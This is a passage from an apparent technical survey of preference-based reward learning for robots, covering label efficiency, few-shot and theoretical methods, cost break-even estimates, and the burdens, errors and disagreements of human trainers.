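Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that trainers will split evenly between them. But each step away leaves the robot two steps further from the goal than a step towards it would, so the second clip has a regret of 4, while the first has a regret of 0. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that a trainer prefers the first clip, which is much closer to what most people would do.

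If people judge this way, the reward model learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage*:

advantage = best total possible if the robot takes this action − best total possible from this state

The best action scores 0 and every worse one scores below 0. In the example, a step towards the goal scores 0, standing still scores −1 and a step away scores −2. The robot finds out after a single step whether it chose well, without first reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that an exact advantage function, used as a reward, leaves the best policies unchanged. Such a function would also make policy training unnecessary, since the robot could take the highest-scoring action in each state.

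A network fitted to a few hundred labels only approximates the exact function, under which no route that returns to its starting point can earn more than 0. If errors push the total for such a loop above 0, the robot may earn more reward by circling than by finishing. This error is easy to make because comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the constant added to the reward at each step. Knox and colleagues studied these errors in randomly generated problems with synthetic labels based on regret, so the size of any saving on a robot is still unclear.

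An engineer can write credit for progress into a reward too. Liu and Chen, in *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction*, combine a rough task reward with a learned one:

training reward = λ × rough task reward + learned reward

The weight λ on the rough reward falls steadily to zero over training. A robot that feeds a patient first learns from the rough reward to bring the spoon to the mouth, which would take many labels to learn without that reward. As λ falls, the labels have more influence on how the robot does this. Liu and Chen report that this greatly improved PEBBLE on a simulated feeding task. The rough reward has no effect by the end of training, so the learned reward must by then be good enough to keep the robot feeding the patient.

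### Few-shot preference learning

Another way to save labels is to reuse what a reward model learned from other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, did this in three stages:

1. A program labels pairs of clips from ten earlier robot-arm tasks. Each task has 25 variations with 6,000 labels apiece, which makes 1.5 million labels.
2. The computer trains a reward model on these labels so that it adapts quickly to any one task.
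3. The robot starts a new task and the trainer answers queries. Whenever new labels arrive, the computer resets the model to its pre-trained weights and refits it to all the labels for the new task.

The second stage uses a method called model-agnostic meta-learning. If ψ stands for the network's weights, it minimises the sum, over the earlier tasks *i*, of

loss on task *i* at the weights ψ − α × (gradient of the loss on task *i* at ψ)

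Those are the weights after one fitting step of size α. The computer therefore picks starting weights that work well after a little fitting, even if they are mediocre before it.

PEBBLE had used 25,000 queries to teach a robot arm to open a drawer, which is about 35 hours of work at five seconds per answer. Hejna and Sadigh used a twentieth as many, 1,250, which would take about an hour and three quarters. They made similar cuts on five other new tasks. With synthetic labels, their robots performed as well as robots trained on the true reward in every task except pressing a button, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful on the reduced budgets. Their method needed fewer labels, but both methods still had to train a policy for each task.

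The 20-fold figure excludes the 1.5 million labels from the first stage. If people had given them, it would take more than 60 new tasks, at 23,750 fewer labels each, to make up for that work. They needed no human labeling because someone had already written a reward for every earlier task. The clips also came from about 13,000 episodes of robot experience. *UBP2* (2026) presents learning with no pre-trained model and no earlier recordings as a more realistic test of label efficiency.

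The experiment closest to teaching a style used a simulated runner that had to run at 1.5 metres per second. After pre-training on ten other speeds, it learned the new one from about 100 queries, while PEBBLE was still far from learning it after 1,000. This was an easy case because the earlier speeds included both slower and faster ones. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward model from scratch would be better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

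Pre-training can also carry over preferences from earlier tasks. When a person gave the labels for closing a door, PEBBLE made good progress, probably because the arm could slam into the door. The pre-trained reward instead encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. Someone who wants a careful robot might like this, but the preference did not come from the trainer.

Hejna and Sadigh then tried policies from simulation on a real Franka arm, with two goal positions for each task. These are the average distances from the goal:

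| Task | Few-shot method | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 6.1 and 5.6 cm | 10.5 and 12.9 cm |
| Push a block | 18.8 and 5.6 cm | 28.0 and 17.3 cm |

The few-shot method came closer to the target every time, but none of the average distances met the threshold for success, which was 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. The policies were not trained on the real arm, so the test shows how well they transferred to it but provides little evidence about savings in real robot time.

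### What theory proves

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that learning from comparisons can take no more robot experience than learning from rewards. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their method puts an extra program between the trainer and an ordinary learning algorithm:

1. The program keeps a list of every reward function that is consistent with the labels so far.
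2. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a piece of behaviour, the program checks whether the functions on the list roughly agree about it. If they do, it returns their value and asks nobody.
3. If they disagree, it asks the trainer to compare that behaviour with a fixed reference clip several times. It turns the share of wins into a reward and crosses off the functions that don't fit.

The 2017 method does a rough version of this by directing queries to clips on which the three reward models in its ensemble disagree.

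With this method, the learning algorithm needs exactly as much robot experience as its guarantee requires with ordinary rewards. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of labels is at most

d² / (α² × g²)

*d* measures how complicated the reward could be. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, *d* is roughly the number of features. The tolerance *g* is the largest error in the rewards at which the algorithm can still find a nearly optimal policy. The slope α (unrelated to the step size in few-shot learning) is the smallest rate at which the trainer's choice probability changes with the difference in reward.

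The bound on the number of labels doesn't depend on how long the robot practises, which fits the finding that people need to label only a tiny fraction of what a robot does. Increasing the number of features in the reward from 5 to 50 multiplies the bound by 100, which is a good reason to use an expert's features when they describe the style well.

The biggest problem is the slope, α. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a clip that is better by 1 point is preferred 73% of the time, and α is about 0.2. At 5 points it is preferred 99.3% of the time, and α drops to 0.0066. If the possible gap between clips rises from 1 to 5, the bound grows almost 900-fold, because nearly every answer is the same and so reveals little about the size of the gap. For example, people will almost always prefer a competent walk to a reference clip of random twitching, whether or not the walk is calm.

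The proof also depends on strong assumptions. The correct reward must be on the program's list, and the program must have the formula that connects rewards to choices. Wang and colleagues show that if the formula is unknown, or the trainer never errs, it may be impossible to identify the best policy from the labels. The method averages repeated answers about the same pair of clips as if they were independent, but a person who sees the pair again will probably repeat the first answer. A single reward also can't represent circular preferences, which people sometimes have. For those, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy.

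Later and parallel work distinguishes more clearly between the number of labels and the amount of robot experience needed. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that collects its robot experience before it asks for any labels. The number of labels then depends on the complexity of the reward and the precision required, but not on how hard the robot's movement is to predict. Halving the permitted shortfall from the best policy quadruples the labels. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) proves a lower limit on the losses any method suffers while learning. One part of this limit comes from the robot's dynamics and another from the preferences, so in the worst case extra labels cannot make up for too little robot experience.

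Theorists have also reduced the number of labels needed when comparisons are lopsided. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that earlier bounds on the number of labels for language models grew exponentially with the range of the reward. Their bound grows only polynomially, because the method regularly replaces the opponent in its comparisons with a recent version of the model, and closer comparisons provide more information. The same idea should help with robots, where a trainer learns to distinguish good walks only after the bad ones have gone, but the proof and experiments concern written answers.

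Many of these algorithms are hard to run. According to *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026), earlier ones for problems with a finite number of states are impractical even when that number is small. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) avoid the hard step by adding random variation to the learned reward and training an ordinary policy on the result. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, their method performed about as well as standard reinforcement learning. It used at most 150 synthetic answers, while the standard run read the true reward 4,915,200 times.

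That contrast is less favourable than it looks, because the preference method updated its policy far more often. It went through 30 rounds of 30 updates, while the standard run made 50 updates in total. If each update used the same amount of experience, the full preference run used 900 / 50 = 18 times as much. It may not have needed all 30 rounds to reach that performance, and they took less than three minutes on one computer. On a real robot, 18 times as much practice would be a much greater burden than collecting 150 answers.

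### A break-even example

Suppose several people own the same robot and each wants a different style. The hours here are assumptions, chosen to show how the costs combine:

- Writing a reward takes an engineer 6 hours per style, including the time to watch the robot and adjust the weights.
- Learning a reward takes an engineer 40 hours once, to build and test the labelling system. Each style then takes 1 hour of labelling by the user and 1 hour of checking by the engineer.

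Only the one-hour figure for labelling has much support, because 700 labels would take up to about an hour. The totals for *n* users are 6*n* and 40 + 2*n*, which are equal when *n* is 10. The table also includes a case in which writing the formula takes only 2 hours, as it did for the backflip.

| Users | Written, 2 hours each | Written, 6 hours each | Learned from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 |
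| 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 40 | 120 | 80 |

Whether labelling or writing formulas takes less time overall depends mostly on how hard the styles are to write down. If every formula takes 2 hours, labelling always takes longer, however many users there are. If the styles are so hard to describe that each formula takes 20 hours, labelling takes less time from the third user on.

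Cutting the number of labels 20-fold would reduce each user's hour to 3 minutes, but it would lower the break-even point only from ten users to just over eight, because the engineer's 40 hours account for most of the total time. Ready-made software that took 8 hours to set up would lower it to two. Users who want the same style can share a formula, so the break-even point should be counted in different styles rather than users.

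Robot experience should be counted separately from human time. If an engineer trains five policies before settling on each formula, and a learned reward needs one run of twice the usual length, ten styles take the equivalent of 50 runs with written rewards and 20 with learned ones. In a simulator, the difference may only add computing time. On a real robot, it could be enough to favor learned rewards, even if writing the formulas took fewer hours than giving feedback.

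## What the feedback demands of the human trainer

In the break-even example, each user spends one hour labelling. During that hour the trainer watches short clips, tells similar movements apart and tries to judge the last pair by the same standard as the first. The trainer may also have to stay available for much longer, because the robot needs to practise between questions.

### Two hundred answers in half an hour

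In *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), two people trained the simulated Half-Cheetah with opposed instructions, one to prefer fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. They watched pairs of 50-step clips looping side by side in a web browser, and each time they chose the better clip, declared a tie or skipped the pair. Each person answered 25 queries in each of eight sessions. After every session, the computer refitted the reward models and the robot practised for 60,000 steps.

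Each trainer gave 200 answers in under 30 minutes, an average of less than 9 seconds each. The 2017 contractors typically took three to five seconds. But both trainers had co-written the paper and knew the robot and the method. Adikari and colleagues say the experiment shows that the method can work with human answers, but doesn't measure how a non-expert would do.

Their main results also used far more feedback. With synthetic teachers, the standard budget for this robot was 3,900 queries per teacher, which would take a person nearly ten hours at 9 seconds per query. The smallest budget they tried was 260 queries, or 39 minutes, and they judged the resulting policies adequate.

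A full training run took three to five hours on average, so a trainer can be on call for an afternoon to give half an hour of answers. Whether the trainer has to wait depends on where the clips come from. In this experiment, every clip came from exploration the robot finished before training began, and the computer picked the pairs at random, so the two trainers could have answered all 200 queries in one sitting. In the 2017 method and PEBBLE, later clips show what the robot has just learned, so the trainer has to come back for them.

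Some trainers wear the robot. A person in an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the legs, can judge a gait by how it feels, including things that no video shows, such as how hard the motors push. But the wearer can't try two gaits at once, and has to compare the second with a memory of the first. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* lists exoskeleton gaits among the behaviours that researchers have fitted to individual users. It also warns that training with a user can expose that user to unsafe movements while the robot is still exploring. This is a much bigger problem for a wearer than for someone at a screen.

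### How much one answer can tell

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two clips has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit, and less if the answer is partly predictable. When the reward model correctly gives one clip a 90% chance of being chosen, the choice carries 0.47 bits on average. Two hundred forced choices therefore carry at most 200 bits, enough to store 25 letters of plain text. Allowing ties adds a third possible answer, which raises the limit to 1.58 bits per choice.

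*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that questions chosen only because the computer can't predict the answers can be too hard for people to answer. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's favourite. If people answered perfectly, a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would cut the range in half, and no question could rule out more. But the two movements look the same, so the user can only guess.

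Their remedy is to subtract the trainer's own uncertainty:

information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − trainer's average uncertainty about the answer

Both uncertainties are in bits. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the trainer's preference exactly, so it measures how hard the question is.

A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 metres per second also divides the range at 5, and it is much easier to answer. To put numbers on this, suppose that a clip loses one point for every metre per second it differs from the user's favourite speed, and that users choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A user who likes 8 metres per second then picks the faster clip 55% of the time in the first query and 99% of the time in the second. Averaging over all favourite speeds gives these results:

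| Query (metres per second) | Robot's uncertainty | Trainer's uncertainty | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 2.5 or 7.5 | 1 bit | 0.26 bits | 0.74 bits |

The easy question is worth about a hundred of the hard ones.

At the time, a popular way to choose queries was *volume removal*. The computer keeps a weight for every possible preference, reduces each weight according to how unlikely that preference made the trainer's answer, and looks for the query that should remove the most weight. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a query with two identical clips gets the best possible score under this rule. Either answer halves every weight, which removes half the total but leaves the weights in the same proportions, so the robot learns nothing. The method had worked in practice only because the search tended to stop at a query with a worse score.

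PEBBLE's rule of picking pairs with a predicted preference near 50% has a similar weakness, since it depends only on the robot's uncertainty. The 2017 rule, which selects pairs for which the reward models' predictions differ, avoids identical clips.

Bıyık and colleagues then compared volume removal with their own rule. Fifteen people gave preferences for a simulated car and a simulated robot that throws objects into baskets, and 12 did so for a real Fetch robot reaching among obstacles. For each robot, participants answered 15 queries chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each query. They found the new rule's queries significantly easier for all three robots. In the two simulations, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart, and at the end they preferred the behaviour learned with the new rule.

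The calculation was manageable because the reward was a weighted sum of features that an expert had chosen. The calculation also depends on a model of how people answer. If that model overestimates what a trainer can see, the computer will still choose questions that are too hard.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a synthetic teacher that declared a tie whenever two clips scored about the same. Picking the pairs that the reward model was unsure about produced more ties than picking at random, yet the robot performed better. The program's ties were always accurate, so the reward model could learn from them that the two clips deserved nearly equal scores. But when a person has to choose between two clips that look alike, the model gets a random answer instead.

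Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop asking. The computer subtracts a penalty, such as the time an answer takes, from the information it expects a question to yield, and stops when the result is negative for every remaining question. Under their assumptions, this rule is optimal. It would help trainers, who otherwise can't tell whether another 50 answers would change anything, but someone has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

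### Commenting on one movement

Trainers can give more than one bit of information at a time by using words. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, had people watch a single movement and type how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, describe the method at greater length and add a way to choose which movement to show.

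The robot was a real arm in a toy kitchen, where it had to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan on the stove. The method has three steps:

1. Before any user arrives, two neural networks learn from recorded movements and sentences that describe how pairs of them differ. One turns each movement into a point and the other turns each sentence into an arrow. The arrow for "move faster" should point from slower movements towards faster ones.
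2. The user watches one movement and comments on it. The computer adds the comment's arrow to the movement's point, which gives the position of an imagined, better movement.
3. The computer fits a reward model in which the imagined movement beats the original. It should also beat the movements that other comments would have produced.

The last condition uses information that a choice between clips doesn't contain. Someone who mentions the stove could have mentioned the speed instead, so distance from the stove probably matters more to them. In the kitchen, the comments were about speed, distance from the pan and success at picking up the spoon. A comment that asks for more or less of one of these is one of six possibilities, so it provides up to 2.6 bits of information.

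Ten people tried both kinds of feedback, with 20 queries each. Half of them started with comments and half with comparisons. Comments took 11.3% less time per query on average, even though people had to type them. With comparisons, people had to watch two movements and sometimes struggled to choose between them. Every five queries, the participants rated the movement that the robot currently ranked highest, and over the whole session they gave significantly higher ratings to the robot that learned from comments. Scores in a final survey were 23.9% higher for comments on average.

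The survey also asked which aspects of each method people found satisfactory:

| Aspect | Comments | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Comparing clips was slower, but more people found it convenient. A trainer who chooses between two clips doesn't have to work out what is wrong with either.

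The same ten people had already practised giving comments in an earlier study with this robot, which may have given comments an advantage. The robot also picked its best movement from 32 recordings instead of training a policy, so the results show how well it learned the preference but not how well it could act on it.

About one comment in six would push the reward in the wrong direction, judging by two simulated tasks in which the arrow for a new sentence pointed the right way for 84.9% and 82.9% of new examples. Guessing would give 50%. The method also works only for comments about objects that appeared in the earlier recordings. Hirota and colleagues give "Be careful around that stove" as an ordinary remark that it can't yet handle.

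Comments should work best when the user can name the problem. For example, a user can easily say that an arm reaching for a spoon is moving "too fast". Participants in Clark and colleagues' study had less success when they tried to correct a four-legged robot's gait in words.

In a further study, ten people commented on movements that the computer had selected for their expected information and on movements selected at random. Survey scores were 8.3% higher for the computer's selections, but people's ratings of the learned behaviour did not differ significantly. With 20 queries and only 32 movements to choose from, the two methods must have shown people many of the same movements.

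### Wrong answers and moving standards

The B-Pref benchmark was designed to find out what happens when a trainer is imperfect. Each of its synthetic teachers has one human weakness:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |
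| Tie-declaring | Calls two clips equal when their scores are close |
| Skipping | Refuses to judge a pair if neither clip is good enough |

The short-sighted teacher gives each step in a clip 10% less weight than the step after it, so a stumble 20 steps before the end has 12% of the effect of a stumble in the last step.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a rebuilt version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from teachers that never gave a wrong answer, including the ones that declared ties or skipped pairs, but often did badly with the mistaken and noisy teachers. On the four-legged robot, a teacher that could declare ties or skip pairs was more useful than a perfect teacher that always had to choose. This improvement is easy to make because it only takes another button.

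Adikari and colleagues were more optimistic about labeling errors. Their method still gave reasonable results on the Half-Cheetah when 15% of the labels were wrong. It had 3,900 labels from each teacher, and random errors partly cancel out across that many.

People's errors are probably less random than those of *B-Pref*'s mistaken teacher, which is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a difficult one. Each *B-Pref* teacher also has only one weakness. The definition of a tie is another assumption. In *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, the tie-declaring teacher calls two clips equal if their rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average in a clip of that length. If the policy earns 800 points in 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 40, and any gap below 4 is a tie. This threshold rises as the robot improves. A human trainer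 might instead notice smaller differences as the robot improves, because a slight limp is easier to see once the robot has stopped falling over.

There is some evidence that people change their standards according to how good the robot is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could take hold of the arm and guide it to the right place whenever they thought it necessary. Half of them supervised a competent robot, which headed for the correct hole in 75% of its 64 attempts, and the other half supervised an incompetent one, which did so in 25%.

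The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its failures. They found the reverse:

| Type of error | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people left uncorrected | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |

People also stepped in earlier with the competent robot. When it moved in the ordinary, efficient way, it had an average of 14% of its path left when people corrected it, compared with 5% for the incompetent robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the competent robot and reacted to the first sign of trouble, but gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the missed failures, because people missed more of them in the first half of the session than in the second.

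The researchers also varied the motion's *legibility*, or how early the arm's path revealed its target. Legibility made no significant difference to how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed.

A robot improves during training, so its trainer may become stricter. Comparisons offer some protection, because a stricter trainer may think less of both clips but should still prefer the same one. Scores and physical corrections, such as the wheelchair takeovers in *ChairNav*, lack this protection. The Yale study didn't test this directly, because each participant's robot stayed equally competent throughout, even though participants were told it was learning from them.

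Trainers can also lose track of which quality they are supposed to judge. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features in plain language before the first query, to help them stay consistent. The 2017 contractors worked from written rules. Neither study shows how consistently people judge when they have only an idea of gracefulness to guide them.

### Two trainers with different tastes

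When labels from several trainers are pooled, disagreement between them looks like error. Suppose one trainer prefers the faster of two clips and another prefers the slower. If each labels the pair once, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives both clips the same score. A reward model trained on pooled labels therefore learns mostly what the trainers agree about.

Adikari and colleagues avoid this by fitting a separate reward model to each trainer's labels. They then train six policies, each with its own mixture of the two rewards:

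reward = w × first trainer's reward + (1 − w) × second trainer's reward

The six policies have different values of *w*, which the computer adjusts during training to keep them spread out. They learn from a shared memory of everything any of them has tried. At the end, each user picks the policy they like best.

With synthetic teachers on four simulated tasks, this approach came closer than the alternatives to matching policies trained on the true rewards. A single policy made no progress when trained on pooled labels or on the average of the two learned rewards.

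Disagreement alone can't easily explain the second failure, in which the Half-Cheetah policy learned nothing from its two teachers. One teacher weighted speed and low effort 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60, so their average was 50 to 50, which should be a reasonable goal for one robot. The scoring also favoured the new method over these two single policies, because each teacher's score was the best recent result from any policy a method had trained, and the new method had trained six. The case for separate reward models is sound in principle, but this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit.

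The human experiment is easier to interpret. A robot trained only on the first trainer's answers ran in long, bounding strides, while one trained only on the second trainer's used a low, crouched gait and covered less ground. A policy trained on both sets of answers produced a gait in between. The researchers judged this from recordings and did not ask anyone else whether the crouch looked calm.

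Giving each user a separate reward model becomes impractical with a thousand users. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* points out that powered leg exoskeletons for medical use in the United States need software validation and clinical evaluation, so a company could hardly get a different policy approved for each customer. Its method therefore sorts people into a fixed number of groups and learns one representative reward for each group.

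The computer sorts users into groups by how well each group's reward predicts their labels. Suppose a user has labelled ten clips, and one group's model gave each of those labels a probability of 0.8 while another's gave 0.6. The probability of all ten labels is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 under the first model and 0.6¹⁰ = 0.006 under the second. If the two groups were equally likely to begin with, the user has about a 95% chance of belonging to the first. The computer then refits each group's reward to its members' labels and sorts everyone again. Users outside a group keep a small influence on its reward, so when a group temporarily has two or three members, its reward isn't fitted to their mistakes.

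In simulated walking and running tasks with few and noisy labels per user, this served users better overall than one shared policy or a separate policy for each. It also uses only existing recordings, so nobody has to stay available while the robot trains.

In this method, each person labels single clips "good" or "bad". These labels are quick to give, but they depend on how strict the person is. Two users with the same taste could end up in different groups if one of them labels nearly everything bad.

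### Who the trainers were

Synthetic teachers are standard in this field, and when researchers do use human feedback, they often give it themselves. Twelve of the works on learning from feedback show the pattern. All twelve used a program for at least some of their tests. They differ in who else took part:

| Trainers besides a program | Works |
|---|---|
| Nobody | B-Pref |
| The researchers | PEBBLE, FLoRA, Bakshi and Bose, LEMUR |
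| The researchers and contractors | Christiano and colleagues |
| Outside participants | Bıyık and colleagues, Hirota and colleagues, Sripathy and colleagues, Clark and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, Wang and Zhao's feeding robot |

The researchers acted as the trainers in five of the twelve studies, and outsiders did in the other seven. Most of the outsiders had an easier job than teaching a robot from scratch. They set the weights of ready-made features, chose among recorded movements, or adjusted a robot that already knew its task. The main exceptions were the 2017 contractors, who followed precise rules, and Yu and colleagues' participants, who picked from videos while a language model wrote the reward. There is very little evidence on how long a newcomer would need to teach a robot a new style by comparing clips, or how many would give up before succeeding.

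Labels from language models spare people the work, but they also leave this question unanswered.

### Compared with writing a reward

An engineer who writes a reward makes far fewer judgements than a trainer who answers 200 queries, but each one takes more knowledge. The engineer has to know what the simulator can measure, choose a formula for it and foresee the effect of adding up the reward over a thousand steps. More than half of Booth and colleagues' experts got this wrong on a small grid. A trainer needs none of this knowledge and can start within minutes.

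Writing a reward is also repetitive, as it was for the practitioners who tuned the Lunar Lander reward. The engineer often has to wait for a whole training run to see the effect of one change. The trainer waits too, but sees new behaviour while the robot is still learning and can object to a fault before it becomes established.

Teaching a robot through feedback still requires some expert work. Researchers wrote the instructions for the 2017 contractors and for the two *LEMUR* trainers. Bıyık and colleagues needed an expert to choose the features, and Hirota and colleagues needed one to decide which qualities the sentences should describe. A household user would have to rely on the manufacturer for that work. Users who pick a style directly from a ready-made space have even less to do but depend even more on whoever built the space.

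Mistakes in labels are also harder to undo than mistakes in a reward formula, where an engineer can find a bad weight and change it. If a trainer presses the wrong key or becomes stricter partway through, the answers stay in the data and nothing marks them as wrong.
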